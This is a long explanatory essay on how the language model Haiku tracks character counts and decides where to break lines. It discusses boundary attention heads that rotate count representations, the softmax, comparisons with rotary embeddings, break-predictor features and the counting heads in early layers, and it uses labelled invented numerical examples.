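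A more precise experiment would change only what the head compares, as Kamath and colleagues did in the banana example. They weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one on the query side of the relevant heads. Attention shifted from one set of heads to the other, and Haiku's answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

One could test the boundary head's role in line breaking by replacing the character count only in the head's query. If the proposed mechanism is right, the head's attention to the newline should change as if the line were longer or shorter, and the probability of a line break should change with it. The patching experiment on the aluminum prompt replaced the count for every later component that reads it, so it cannot isolate the boundary head's contribution.

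## How a boundary head compares the count with the line width

At each word of a line, a boundary head's query carries the character count, $i$. The key at the previous newline carries the line width, $k$, because Haiku's newline tokens have their own features for the number of characters between adjacent newlines. The head's QK map aligns a count of $i$ with a width of $i + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the head's offset. So the newline's attention score is highest when the line has about $\epsilon$ characters left.

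For a head with an offset of 5 and a document 50 characters wide, the score is low for most of the line, so the head attends mainly to other tokens. As the count approaches 45, the score rises and attention moves to the newline. The OV map then adds information to the current word's residual stream that later layers can use as a sign that the line is nearly full.

Gurnee and colleagues call this a twist. In the residual stream, the probe for a given count is most similar to the probe for the same width, but their cosine similarity never exceeds about 0.25. After the head's QK map, the count probe best matches the probe for a slightly larger width, with a similarity close to 1. Without this shift, the score would peak when the line was already full, which is too late for a warning.

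A similarity near 1 is weaker evidence than it seems, because a head that keeps only a few directions of the residual stream tends to produce large similarities, positive or negative, between whatever it keeps. The stronger evidence is that the high values follow a line just off the diagonal of the grid across the whole range of widths. To measure a head's offset, the researchers take the best match in each row of the grid and average the differences between width and count.

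### An invented example

Suppose that the model stored character counts on a circle, 2 degrees apart, so that a count of $i$ sat at an angle of $2i$ degrees. The 150 counts would cover just under 300 degrees, and the two ends would not meet. Suppose also that line widths lay on an identical circle and that the head rotated the counts forward by 10 degrees. (Haiku's actual curves are more complicated, and all the numbers in this example are invented.)

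The query then points at $2i + 10$ degrees and the key at $2k$ degrees. If both have length one, their dot product is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s = \cos\big(2k - (2i + 10)\big) = \cos\big(2(k - i - 5)\big).$$

The score now depends only on the difference between the count and the width, so a single rotation works at any width. A head that memorised pairs of counts and widths would have to learn each width separately. On a line 50 characters wide, the head rotates a count of 45 from 90 to 100 degrees, where the width of 50 lies. On a line 120 characters wide, it rotates a count of 115 from 230 to 240 degrees, where the width of 120 lies. The score is 1 in both cases.

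The head can only be as accurate as the width stored at the newline. In the aluminum prompt, the document wraps at 50 characters but the last finished line has only 47. If the key held 47 instead of 50, the invented head would respond most strongly at a count of 42 instead of 45.

One circle gives a broad peak. The score is $\cos 20° = 0.94$ when the count is 10 characters from the ideal, and still $\cos 40° = 0.77$ when it is 20 characters away. This head would barely distinguish a line with 5 characters left from one with 15.

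More dimensions make the peak narrower. Add a second circle with the counts 4 degrees apart and a third with the counts 6 degrees apart, and let the head rotate these by 20 and 30 degrees. Each rotation still moves every count forward by 5 characters. The three circles take up six dimensions, the same number that the researchers used to describe Haiku's count curve. If the head gives the circles equal weight, the score at a distance of $d$ characters from the peak is

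$$s(d) = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\cos 2d + \cos 4d + \cos 6d\right),$$

again in degrees. At 10 characters from the peak it is 0.74, and at 20 characters only 0.15. The faster circles fall out of step sooner and pull the average down.

A single circle is enough for the comparison to work. The extra dimensions make it more precise but also cause slight ringing, in which the score falls to $-0.44$ at 37 characters from the peak, then climbs back to just above zero at 64.

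### How the softmax suppresses weaker matches

To turn these scores into attention, one also needs the competing scores and the lengths of the query and key, which the cosines leave out. Suppose that the lengths multiply every cosine by 10, and that all the other positions together compete as strongly as one token with a score of 8. The newline's share of the attention is then

$$a = \frac{e^{10s}}{e^{10s} + e^{8}}.$$

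| Characters from the peak | Score, one circle | Attention, one circle | Score, three circles | Attention, three circles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 88% | 1.00 | 88% |
| 10 | 0.94 | 80% | 0.74 | 34% |
| 20 | 0.77 | 42% | 0.15 | 0.1% |
| 64 | −0.62 | under 0.01% | 0.02 | 0.04% |

With three circles, a score of 0.74 still gets a third of the attention, but a score of 0.15 gets almost none. The rebound at 64 characters also disappears. Gurnee and colleagues see the same ripples when they pass the probes through Haiku's boundary heads, and they explain that the softmax makes the model robust to the ripples.

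This explanation works only if the scores are large enough. If the lengths multiplied each cosine by 3 instead of 10, and the competition had a score of 1, the newline would still get 88% of the attention at the peak, but it would also get 36% at a distance of 20 characters and 28% at 64. Cosine similarities cannot show which case Haiku is closer to, but the researchers also measured attention directly and found that each boundary head has a clear peak.

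Earlier newlines also compete for the head's attention. In text wrapped at a fixed width, they all carry similar widths, so the twist alone would give them similar scores. This may do little harm, because a head that divides its attention among several newlines with the same width still retrieves much the same information.

The score also hardly changes near its maximum. In the example with three circles, moving one character away from the peak lowers the newline's attention by 0.3 percentage points, while moving from 10 characters away to 11 lowers it by 10 points. Attention is the same at equal distances on either side of the peak. A single head therefore gives only an imprecise measure of how many characters remain, which is one reason Haiku uses several with different offsets.

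### Why one dimension is not enough

Now suppose that the model stored the count as a distance along one direction $u$, and the width as a distance along one direction $w$. The query would be $i\,W_Q u$ and the key $k\,W_K w$, so their dot product would be

$$(i\,W_Q u)\cdot(k\,W_K w) = c\,ik,$$

where $c$ is a fixed number that depends on the head's weights. On any given line, the width is constant and the score changes by the same amount with every character. It has no peak. Changing the weights would make the slope steeper, shallower or negative, but it would remain a straight line.

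The product can also be the same for a line that is nearly full and one that is not. A count of 45 on a line of width 50 gives $2{,}250c$, and so does a count of 25 on a line of width 90. The first line has 5 characters left and the second has 65. Moving the zero point of either scale gives a product like $(i + a)(k + b)$, which has the same two problems. This is why Gurnee and colleagues say a one-dimensional comparison has "no natural threshold".

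Their argument is slightly too strong, because a head may have more to work with than these two quantities. Many directions in the residual stream are active at every token or every newline, and a head could use them as constants. With a query of $(i, 1)$ and a key of $(1, -k)$, the dot product is

$$i \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot (-k) = i - k.$$

This score depends only on the difference, and the softmax could turn it into a threshold. If the competing positions had a combined score of $-5$, the newline would get half of the attention when 5 characters were left, and more when fewer were left.

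So some comparisons are still possible when each quantity is stored along a line, and a later study of how other models compare written numbers found no rotation. But a score of $i - k$ keeps rising as the line fills and after it is full, so no head could use it to respond most strongly at 5 or 15 characters remaining, as a boundary head does. This score would also require the model to store the count in the length of a vector, which normalisation makes difficult.

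### Which curves a linear map can slide

A boundary head rotates the count curve in the sense that it applies a learned linear map that slides the curve along itself. On a circle, this is an ordinary rotation. In six dimensions, it can be three rotations at once, each in its own plane. The angles come from training the head's query and key weights, not from the architecture, and those weights could also stretch or flatten the curve.

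Sliding the count curve forward by 5 characters has the same effect on the score as sliding the width curve back by 5. This is because the score depends on the query and key weights only through their product, which *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026), following Elhage and colleagues, writes as the single matrix $W_Q^\top W_K$.

A linear map can't slide most curves along themselves. A linear map on six dimensions is completely determined by where it sends six independent points. If it has to slide a curve of 150 points forward by 5 places, getting six independent points right fixes the whole map, and 139 other points still have to land in the right places. They will do so only if the curve has a very regular shape. Gurnee and colleagues note that a generic curved embedding has no such map. Their simulation of points on a sphere produces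 curves that ripple like Haiku's but cannot slide along themselves.

The paper also gives a construction in which the map does exist. It starts from $X$, the ideal similarity matrix used to explain ringing. Each entry of $X$ depends only on the distance between two counts on a circle. Let $e_i$ be the vector with a 1 in place $i$ and zeros elsewhere. The similarities between the vectors $v_i = X^{1/2} e_i$ are then exactly the entries of $X$.

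Let $\rho$ be the cyclic shift, a linear map that moves every coordinate one place along, so that $\rho e_i = e_{i+1}$ and the last coordinate becomes the first. Adding one to every count leaves all the differences between counts unchanged, so it makes no difference whether one applies $X$ or the shift first:

$$\rho X = X \rho.$$

The same is true of $X^{1/2}$. The shift therefore moves each vector to the next one on the curve:

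$$\rho v_i = \rho X^{1/2} e_i = X^{1/2} \rho e_i = X^{1/2} e_{i+1} = v_{i+1}.$$

So far the curve occupies $n$ dimensions, whereas the low-dimensional approximation keeps only the leading eigenvectors of $X$. If $u$ is an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$, then

$$X(\rho u) = \rho X u = \lambda\, \rho u,$$

so the shifted vector is an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. This means that the shift never mixes the directions the model keeps with those it discards, provided that the cut does not separate the sine of a wave from its cosine. If $\pi$ is the projection onto the directions kept, it also commutes with the shift, and

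$$\rho(\pi v_i) = \pi(\rho v_i) = \pi v_{i+1}.$$

The shortened vectors lie on a rippled curve in a few dimensions, and a linear map still moves each of them one place along it. Applying the map five times gives an offset of 5. In the plane of the $m$-th wave, each step is a rotation by $360m/n$ degrees. The invented example with three circles sets $n = 180$, omits the constant term and weights the three slowest waves equally, so its steps are 2, 4 and 6 degrees.

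The same mathematics applies to the original transformer, which marked each token's position with sine and cosine waves of several frequencies. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) uses the formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum to show that a rotation matrix shifts such a code by any fixed offset, and concludes that a model should easily learn to attend by relative position. The original transformer's designers chose a code that allowed this shift, but Haiku had to learn both its code for the character count and the weights that shift it.

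Sine and cosine waves fit Haiku's curve almost as well as principal components do, so the curve is close to one that can be shifted exactly. It deviates mainly because the count features widen.

This widening could affect the offset. If neighbouring counts were 2 degrees apart near the start of the curve and 1 degree apart near the end, a rotation of 10 degrees would cover 5 characters in the first region and 10 in the second. The head would then respond further from the end of the line on wide lines than on narrow ones. Its weights could partly correct for this by stretching the curve as well as rotating it. A head's average offset is a useful summary, but it may not hold equally well at every width.

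The researchers say the mechanism works for arbitrary line widths, and their grid supports this for widths up to 150 characters, the largest they had probes for. They add in a note that the mechanism also generalises to other separators, such as double newlines or the vertical bars in tables, because the QK map can handle the offset while the OV map copies the type of separator. That follows from how attention heads work, but the keys on those separators would still need to carry a width in a compatible form.

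### Twisting as distortion

Other researchers have used the word "twist" for something different. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for similar geometry in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B, three open-weight models. They studied the nesting depth of brackets, the indentation of Python code, positions in tables and the size of written numbers. For each attention head, they took the average activation for every value of a quantity, multiplied these averages by the head's query weights, and compared the distances between them before and after:

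$$\text{twist score} = 1 - \operatorname{corr}(\text{distances before},\ \text{distances after}).$$

The twist score measures how much the head distorts the curve. A perfect rotation preserves every distance, so its score is zero. The head in the invented example above would therefore not be classed as a twister, even though it lines up counts and widths exactly. A real head also discards many directions, which can change the distances, but the sliding adds nothing to the score.

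A head can also have a high twist score without keeping the values in order. In Qwen3-4B, the highest score was 0.80 for indentation and 0.72 for the size of numbers. Bassi and Tomar then checked whether the values still ran in order along the main direction of the transformed averages. In the heads that twisted most, the rank correlation was at least 0.77 for indentation but at most 0.23 for numbers, so those heads had not kept the numbers in order.

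Bassi and Tomar show that some heads in Qwen rearrange an ordered curve without losing its order. Comparing two quantities might require this, but they did not observe a comparison. They transformed one quantity with the query weights and did not look for a second quantity on the key side that matched it at a fixed offset. They equate the indentation heads' behaviour with what Gurnee and colleagues found for character counting, but their results don't support so close a parallel.

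### Rotary position embeddings

The twist is also easy to confuse with rotary position embeddings, a standard component of many language models that also rotates queries and keys. *WavePrune* (2026) explains that the ordinary dot product of a query and a key contains no information about where the two tokens are in the text. Rotary embeddings add this information by rotating each query and key by an amount that depends on its token's position, just before the dot product.

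For a query $q$ at position $t$ and a key $k_j$ at position $j$, with $R_t$ the rotation for position $t$, the result is

$$(R_t\, q)\cdot(R_j\, k_j) = q \cdot (R_{j-t}\, k_j).$$

Only the distance between the two tokens remains, much as only the difference between the line width and the count remains in a boundary head. Both methods compute a subtraction as a difference of angles.

However, rotary embeddings subtract token positions, which the model doesn't have to compute, while the boundary head subtracts two quantities that earlier layers have computed and stored in the residual stream. The distance in tokens back to the newline is a poor substitute for the character count, because a line of 42 characters may contain eight tokens or fifteen, depending on its words. That distance also gives no information about the document's line width.

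Rotary embeddings also follow a fixed formula. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) describes them as rotations of successive pairs of coordinates, with the same matrices for every head. A twist is part of a head's learned weights, so two heads in the same layer can have different offsets. Most heads have no offset.

The offset in Haiku's boundary heads cannot come from rotary embeddings, because Gurnee and colleagues obtained their grid by multiplying the probes by $W_Q$ and $W_K$ without using token positions. In a model that uses rotary embeddings, the learned and positional rotations would combine in the final score. The positional rotation could help a head choose the most recent newline over earlier ones of the same width, but it could also shift or blur the learned offset, because lines of equal length contain different numbers of tokens.

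## Several boundary heads combined, and the decision to break the line

A boundary head's attention to the newline rises to a peak and then falls, so two different distances from the end of the line can produce the same output. In an example from Gurnee and colleagues, head 0 has similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters remaining. The difference matters for a word like "aluminum", which fits in 17 characters but not in 5.

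Haiku gets around this by using several boundary heads with different offsets. Their outputs add up to a much better estimate of how many characters remain on the line. Later layers compare this estimate with the length of the next word, using a simpler method that needs no rotation.

### Three heads in one layer

Two other boundary heads, 1 and 2, are in the same layer as head 0. To compare the three, the researchers trained a new set of probes, one for each count of remaining characters below 40. They measured how strongly each head attends to the newline at each distance from the end of the line, and how large its output is in the space of these probes. Each head's response peaks at a different distance, and the three curves overlap.

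A single head is least informative near its peak, and the softmax adds to this problem. If the competing scores stay fixed, a small change $\Delta s$ in the newline's score changes its share of the attention, $a$, by about

$$\Delta a \approx a(1-a)\,\Delta s.$$

The factor $a(1-a)$ is 0.25 when the newline gets half of the attention, but less than 0.05 when it gets 95% or 5%. A head therefore measures distance best on the slopes of its response curve, and poorly at the top and in the tails.

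The published ranges fit this picture. Head 0's output varies most from 0 to 10 characters remaining and again from 15 to 20. These look like the two slopes of a single peak somewhere between 10 and 15, and 11, the midpoint between 5 and 17, lies in that gap. Head 1 varies most from 10 to 20 characters, and head 2 from 5 to 15. Together they cover the last 20 characters of the line:

| Characters remaining | Heads whose output varies most |
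|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0 |
| 5–10 | 0 and 2 |
| 10–15 | 1 and 2 |
| 15–20 | 0 and 1 |

The other two heads both change where head 0 is flat. The researchers call the algorithm "stereoscopic" because it resembles judging depth from two viewpoints, although they acknowledge that the heads usually come in threes. They found similar sets of about three heads in other layers, with similar relative offsets, but don't explain why Haiku repeats the arrangement. It may be because the later sets use a more precise character count, since that estimate improves over the first few layers.

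Boundary heads can be offset in either direction. In an appendix, Gurnee and colleagues show three side by side: one matches each character count with the same line width, another with a larger width, and the third with a smaller one. The third head's attention should peak only after the line has passed the stored width, but it would still be rising over the final few characters, so the head could tell small distances apart without the ambiguity of a peak. The count can also pass the stored width on a normal line if the previous line ended early.

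### Why one head writes along a straight line

When a boundary head attends more to the newline, it has to attend less to everything else. Let $u$ be the vector the head would write if it attended only to the newline, and $m$ the vector it would write if it attended only to the other positions. With a share $a$ of its attention on the newline, it writes

$$h = a\,u + (1-a)\,m = m + a\,(u - m).$$

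If $u$ and $m$ stay roughly the same, every output lies on the line segment from $m$ to $u$, at a point that depends only on $a$. As the line of text fills up, the output moves along the segment towards $u$ until the head reaches its peak, then moves back through the same points. Head 0 gives similar outputs at 5 and 17 characters because its output passes roughly the same point once in each direction.

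This is a simple case of a general result. Because attention weights are positive and add up to one, a head's output lies in the convex hull of the vectors it can copy, which is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains them all. Two vectors give a segment and three give a triangle. With several heads, the combined output lies in the Minkowski sum of their hulls, which is the set of all sums of one point from each hull. Two segments that point in different directions give a parallelogram. *Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Helps Solve Toxicity Detection and Generation* (2023) proves this for language models, and *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) reaches the same result in a study of the vision model DINO.

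The straight segment is an idealisation, because $m$ varies with the words on the line and $u$ may depend on the line width stored at the newline. But the output of each of Haiku's three heads, averaged over many tokens, is almost one-dimensional.

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) describes a head, in a model trained to multiply, that divides its attention between two digits in fixed shares, so its output varies with the digits. The possible outputs form clusters, with the pattern for one digit repeated on a smaller scale around each value of the other. In a boundary head, by contrast, the shares vary while the vectors stay roughly the same, so the output contains little more than one number.

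### Two heads with different offsets

A small invented example shows what a second head adds. Suppose that head A pays most attention to the newline at 11 characters remaining and head B at 5. Each gives the newline 90% of its attention at the peak and 5 percentage points less for every character away from it. Suppose also that the two heads write in directions at right angles to each other, so that one can plot their combined output as a point, with A's attention as the horizontal coordinate and B's as the vertical one. (This leaves out the constant contribution of $m$, which only moves the whole picture.)

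| Characters remaining | Head A | Head B | Sum, right angles | Sum, same direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.75 | (0.45, 0.75) | 1.20 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.90 | (0.60, 0.90) | 1.50 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 0.75 | (0.75, 0.75) | 1.50 |
| 11 | 0.90 | 0.60 | (0.90, 0.60) | 1.50 |
| 14 | 0.75 | 0.45 | (0.75, 0.45) | 1.20 |
| 17 | 0.60 | 0.30 | (0.60, 0.30) | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.15 | (0.45, 0.15) | 0.60 |

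Head A gives 0.60 at both 5 and 17 characters, and head B gives 0.75 at both 2 and 8. But no two of the combined points coincide, and the points for 5 and 17 are 0.6 apart. The seven points are evenly spaced, about 0.21 apart, along a path with corners at 5, where head B peaks, and at 11, where head A peaks. With smoother attention curves, the corners would become bends.

The last column shows that the heads need to write in different directions as well as have different offsets. If both heads wrote in the same direction, their outputs would add up to a single number, which would be the same at 5, 8 and 11 characters. The direction each head writes in depends on its OV map and what it attends to.

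If two heads attended independently, the sum of their outputs could fall anywhere in a parallelogram. The sum for two boundary heads follows only a curve through it, because both attention shares depend on the same distance to the end of the line. The early heads that count characters also add their outputs to build the count curve.

After finding one boundary head, Gurnee and colleagues correctly predicted that there must be others, because a single head could not produce a curved output. This supports the geometric account, although they did not predict how many more heads there would be or where their peaks would be.

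The first part of the argument is weaker because it depends on an added condition. An MLP could bend a straight output into a curve, so the researchers require that MLPs contribute nothing to the representation. The second part doesn't need this condition. If a head gives exactly the same output at two distances, no later MLP can distinguish them from that output alone, so the missing information has to come from somewhere else, such as a head with a different offset.

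### The curve for characters remaining

The sum of the three heads' outputs is an evenly spaced curve in two dimensions. Those two dimensions hold 92% of the variance in Haiku's representation of characters remaining, while the character count needs six dimensions to reach 95%. The researchers attribute the difference to range, since the count runs up to 150 but the probes for characters remaining stop below 40, which leaves fewer values to keep apart.

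The boundary-detecting features divide this curve into overlapping stretches, much as the count features divide theirs. These features appear about a third of the way through the model. The researchers compare them to boundary cells, neurons that fire when an animal is at a particular distance from a wall or other edge.

To test whether Haiku uses the two-dimensional subspace, the researchers repeated the two experiments they had run on the character count. When they ablated the subspace, the loss rose substantially only where the next token was a newline. At the end of the aluminum prompt, 8 characters remain. When the researchers replaced the average vector for 8 with the average for another number, the probability of a newline changed.

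The reference point for the patching test is 10 characters, the length of " aluminum." If Haiku uses the subspace to determine whether the word fits, the newline should become less likely as the substituted value approaches 10. The exact threshold depends on how far ahead the model looks, because with 9 characters left, "aluminum" would fit but its full stop would not. The change should also be gradual, because Haiku's estimates are noisy.

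This experiment intervenes later in the computation than the one on the character count. It replaces the number of characters remaining, which is the result of the boundary heads' comparison, whereas the count is one of the inputs. Showing that the count has its effect through the number of characters remaining would require changing the count while holding that number fixed.

A more serious worry is that the averages may contain more than distance. Lines end more often when few characters remain, so vectors averaged at those positions could already include part of the model's prediction of a newline. Replacing them might change that prediction directly, without a comparison with the next word. This is less likely if the averages come from the layers where the boundary-detecting features first appear, well before the features that promote a newline.

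The published test uses only the aluminum prompt. Repeating it on the version that ends in "tin" would help settle the matter. Because " tin." needs only 5 characters, the same substitutions should change the prediction at a much lower value. If the subspace held only a general tendency to predict newlines, the threshold would not be expected to depend on the length of the word.

### Comparing the space with the next word

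After the boundary heads run, the last word's residual stream contains both an estimate of the characters remaining and Haiku's prediction of the next word. Because both are at the same position, the model can compare them without attention.

This comparison is also simpler than the earlier one. A boundary head has to respond most strongly at a particular difference, but the final decision needs only a threshold because the word either fits or doesn't, so a weighted sum is enough.

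Suppose that Haiku stored the characters remaining, $i$, as a distance along a direction $p$, and the length of the next word, $j$, as a distance along a direction $q$ at right angles to it. (Both directions have length one.) The residual stream would then contain the sum $ip + jq$, and a later component could read it along the direction $p - q$:

$$(p - q)\cdot(ip + jq) = i - j.$$

The result is negative when the word is too long. If the line has 8 characters left, "aluminum", which takes 9 with its space, gives $-1$, and "tin", which takes 4, gives 4. Points with the same value of $i - j$ lie on a line, or on a plane in three dimensions, so one flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

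Gurnee and colleagues found an arrangement close to this about 90% of the way through the model. They averaged the activations at each number of characters remaining and each length of the next token, for values from 1 to 15. A principal component analysis of these averages placed the two quantities in nearly orthogonal subspaces, each as a gently curved line. The researchers then added every average for characters remaining to every average for token length, and found that a plane separated the sums correctly. (The paper gives the condition for breaking the line as $i - j \geq 0$, but with its own definitions, that is the side where the word fits.)

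The right angle is helpful but not essential. If $p$ and $q$ have a dot product of $c$, a component can still recover $i - j$ by reading along

$$n = \frac{p - q}{1 - c}, \qquad \|n\| = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1 - c}}.$$

A longer $n$ amplifies noise in the residual stream more. The length of $n$ is 1.4 when the directions are at right angles and 4.5 when $c = 0.9$, so directions that similar would make the comparison about three times as noisy. If the directions were the same, the vector would contain only $i + j$, and the comparison would be impossible because a word of 3 characters with 10 remaining would look the same as a word of 10 with 3 remaining.

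Opposite directions would be even better for this one decision, because the length of $n$ would fall to 1. But then the vector would contain only the difference, and later layers could no longer read the two quantities separately.

The near-orthogonality may not be a special design. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always close to a right angle, so storing the two quantities independently would usually be enough to make Haiku's decision linear. A study of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model, found a similar additive arrangement when the model compares two written numbers.

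### How well the plane works on real text

The sums of averages are artificial points, so the researchers also tested the plane on real data. It predicted whether the next token should be a newline with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.91. Given a random position where a newline should follow and another where it shouldn't, the plane ranks the first higher 91% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the errors come from reducing the activations to three dimensions, and others from Haiku's mistakes about the next word.

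A rule that ignored the next word might also do well, so an AUC of 0.91 may be less impressive than it sounds. If the characters remaining and the length of the next word were independent and each equally likely to take any value from 1 to 15, ranking positions only by how few characters remained would give an AUC of 0.83. The AUC would be higher if words varied less in length, and it would be 1 if they were all the same length.

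The researchers do not report this baseline for their data, so it is unclear how much the word-length direction adds. The pair of prompts ending in "aluminum" and "tin" is better evidence that Haiku takes the next word into account.

### Break predictors and break suppressors

The sparse features show the same comparison on an individual prompt. In the attribution graph for the aluminum prompt, the most influential feature is a late one that is active when the next word would make the line too long. It makes a newline more likely and "aluminum" less likely. Its two largest inputs are a feature that promotes the word "aluminum" and a boundary-detecting feature that the boundary head activates.

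Gurnee and colleagues call features of this kind break predictors. They are active only if the next token is too long for the space left on the line, whereas boundary-detecting features respond to that space whatever the next token is. Other features, called break suppressors, are active when the next token only just fits, and they make a newline less likely. Both kinds belong to larger families of features.

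Break suppressors suggest that the single plane is a simplification. A feature that responds only when a word just fits needs both a lower and an upper limit on the spare space, and a single plane provides only one. These features therefore make a more detailed comparison than the plane alone, which the model can do because its MLPs can combine several thresholds.

Some of these features also affect ordinary words. For example, one break predictor and one break suppressor both make longer tokens less likely in general. This helps if Haiku is wrong about the next word or about whether the line should end, because whatever comes next on the line has to be short enough to fit.

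Break predictors sometimes also respond at tokens that have no width. For example, Haiku's vocabulary includes a token marking that the next word begins with a capital letter, and this marker has to stay next to its word. A break predictor can be active at the marker if the word after it is too long for the line, so its response does not always depend on the length of the very next token.

### When the next word is uncertain or has several tokens

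The linear rule is easiest to apply when one next word is much more likely than any other, but often several words of different lengths are plausible. A more general method would give the newline the combined probability of every word that doesn't fit. If the candidates were "aluminum" at 70% and "tin" at 30%, with 8 characters left, the newline would get 70% and "tin" would stay at 30%.

Gurnee and colleagues looked for this by comparing Haiku's predictions at the end of a line with its predictions on the same text without newlines. Under the general method, the words that fit should have the same probabilities in both cases. The two distributions were quite different, so Haiku doesn't seem to work this way. The test isn't conclusive, because removing the newlines also changes the kind of document the text appears to come from, which could itself alter the predictions.

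Words made of several tokens are a bigger gap. Suppose a tokenizer split "aluminum" into " alum" and "inum". The first piece has only 5 characters and would fit in the remaining 8, so a rule based on the next token would continue the line and run out of room partway through the word. Haiku would need to estimate the length of the whole word before writing its first piece. The researchers say there must be further structure here that they could not see. Their averages also use the length of the true next token. This assumes that the model predicts that token perfectly, and it omits the rest of a longer word.

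They also did not study how Haiku allows for errors in its own count, or how it adapts when the line width changes partway through a document. They left aside the further complications of text such as Markdown links and LaTeX footnote commands.

The researchers also found a family of features in Haiku that respond to how many characters were still available when the previous line broke. This helps predict the next word, because a short word would have fit on the previous line. If a line breaks with 8 characters to spare, the next line should begin with a word of at least 8 letters, which allows "aluminum" and rules out "tin".

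## How several attention heads add up the character count

To give the boundary heads a character count, Haiku has to learn the length of each token in its vocabulary and, at each position in the text, add up the lengths of the tokens since the last newline. Attention heads in layers 0 and 1 do most of this computation. Gurnee and colleagues call it the most complicated mechanism they studied.

The paper's account omits the MLPs because attention outputs affect the count representation four times as much. The MLPs still contribute noticeably, so the description below is an approximation.

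### Token lengths in the embedding

The embedding vector that Haiku looks up for each token already contains information about the token's length. The researchers averaged these vectors over all tokens of the same length, from 1 to 14 characters, and ran a principal component analysis on the averages. The first three components account for 70% of the variance. The lengths form a rough circle along the first two components and oscillate along the third.

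This looks like a small version of the count curve, and the same caution about principal component analysis applies. The averages may also reflect differences other than token length, since one-character tokens are often punctuation marks and 12-character tokens are mostly whole words.

Sparse features divide the lengths more crudely. In layer 0, the researchers found partly overlapping features for short, medium and long words. Some common tokens activate none of these features. The researchers suspect that Haiku has a dedicated feature for each such token, which represents its length along with its other properties.

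### The newline as an attention sink

Gurnee and colleagues first describe a toy model in which one head does all the counting. When little else attracts a head's attention, it goes to a default position called an attention sink. In the toy model, the sink is the previous newline. All the head's attention is there at the start of the line, and each new token takes a fixed share $\alpha$ away from the newline.

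Suppose that the newline contributes nothing to the output and that a token with $c_i$ characters contributes $c_i d$, where $d$ is a fixed direction. After $j$ tokens, the head writes

$$h = (1 - \alpha j)\cdot 0 + \sum_{i=1}^{j} \alpha\, c_i\, d = \alpha\, C d,$$

where $C$ is the character count. The count is exact, and the model stores it as a distance along $d$.

The newline's share of attention falls to zero after $1/\alpha$ tokens. For $\alpha = 1/20$, that is 20 tokens, or about 90 characters at Haiku's average of 4.5 characters per token. The softmax also makes it hard to give each token a fixed share. If the newline's exponentiated score were always 10 times that of an ordinary token, each ordinary token would receive a share of $1/(10 + j)$ after $j$ tokens, which shrinks as the line grows. Going from 20 tokens to 40 would then increase the output by only 20%. Even if the toy head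 worked perfectly, it would store the count along a straight line, which a boundary head could not rotate.

Haiku's counting heads also use the newline as a sink, but each covers only part of the line. A head attends to the newline for the first $s$ tokens, then spreads its attention over up to $r$ recent tokens. The values of $s$ and $r$ differ from head to head.

The share of attention on the newline therefore roughly indicates how many tokens are on the line. If all the attention is on the newline, there are at most about $s$ tokens, and if none is, there are at least $s + r$. The OV map converts this into characters at about 4 per token, the median length. The head's output therefore represents about $4s$ characters when it attends only to the newline and about $4(s + r)$ when it no longer attends to it at all. The OV map then adjusts the estimate according to whether the tokens the head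 attends to are longer or shorter than usual.

The researchers measured these attention patterns but do not explain how the query and key weights produce them. A head in layer 0 receives only token embeddings and any position information the model supplies. To keep attending to the newline for exactly the first few tokens, it presumably uses both the tokens' positions and their identities.

### Head L0H1 on one line

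The best-described counting head is L0H1 (layer 0, head 1). It attends to the newline for about the first 4 tokens, then spreads its attention over the previous 4 to 8 tokens.

While L0H1 attends to the newline, its output has a positive dot product with the probes for counts of 5 to 20 and a negative one with those for 30 to 80. This range is reasonable because three tokens usually total about 15 characters and rarely more than 30. Once the head no longer attends to the newline, its default output corresponds to a count of about 40, or roughly eight tokens of 5 characters each, including spaces. If the tokens it attends to have fewer than 4 characters, it promotes counts of 10 to 35 and suppresses those above 40. Tokens of 5 or more characters have the opposite effect. When the head attends to both the newline and other tokens, its output is a weighted mixture of these cases.

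A simplified version shows what such a head can and can't measure. Let $s = 4$ and $r = 6$, so that the default after leaving the newline is $4 \times 10 = 40$. Suppose that the newline's share $a$ falls evenly from 1 at the fourth token to 0 at the tenth, so $a = 1 - (j-4)/6$. The estimate before any correction is then

$$16a + 40(1-a) = 16 + 24 \cdot \frac{j-4}{6} = 4j.$$

Between the fourth token and the tenth, the head's output is in effect the token count multiplied by 4. The output stays at 16 before the fourth token and at 40 after the tenth.

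For the correction, suppose that the head gives equal attention to each token since the fourth, and adds the difference between that token's length and 4. The table follows it through the last line of the aluminum prompt, "element with atomic number 13, also called", assuming that the tokenizer splits the line into eight tokens. (The shares and corrections are idealised, and Haiku's own corrections are less exact.)

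| Token | Length | True count | Newline's share | Before correction | Correction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| element | 7 | 7 | 100% | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| with | 5 | 12 | 100% | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| atomic | 7 | 19 | 100% | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| number | 7 | 26 | 100% | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| 13 | 3 | 29 | 83% | 20 | −1 | 19 |
| , | 1 | 30 | 67% | 24 | −4 | 20 |
| also | 5 | 35 | 50% | 28 | −3 | 25 |
| called | 7 | 42 | 33% | 32 | 0 | 32 |

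The estimate stays constant for the first four tokens. After that, it rises by exactly the length of each new token but stays 10 characters too low. The head never attends to the first four tokens, so the estimate includes 16 characters for them instead of 26.

A head that moved its attention off the newline sooner would give a better estimate here. With $s = 1$ and $r = 7$, the same rule would use an assumed length of 4 characters for "element" and measured lengths for the other seven tokens, giving 39 at "called". However, that head would reach its limit after eight tokens, two tokens before L0H1. Neither head could estimate the count well near the end of a 25-token line.

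Most of the counting heads attend more to longer tokens, so token length affects both their attention weights and the vectors they copy. Because each head's OV map fits its own attention pattern, researchers have to study the two together.

### What the heads' outputs add up to

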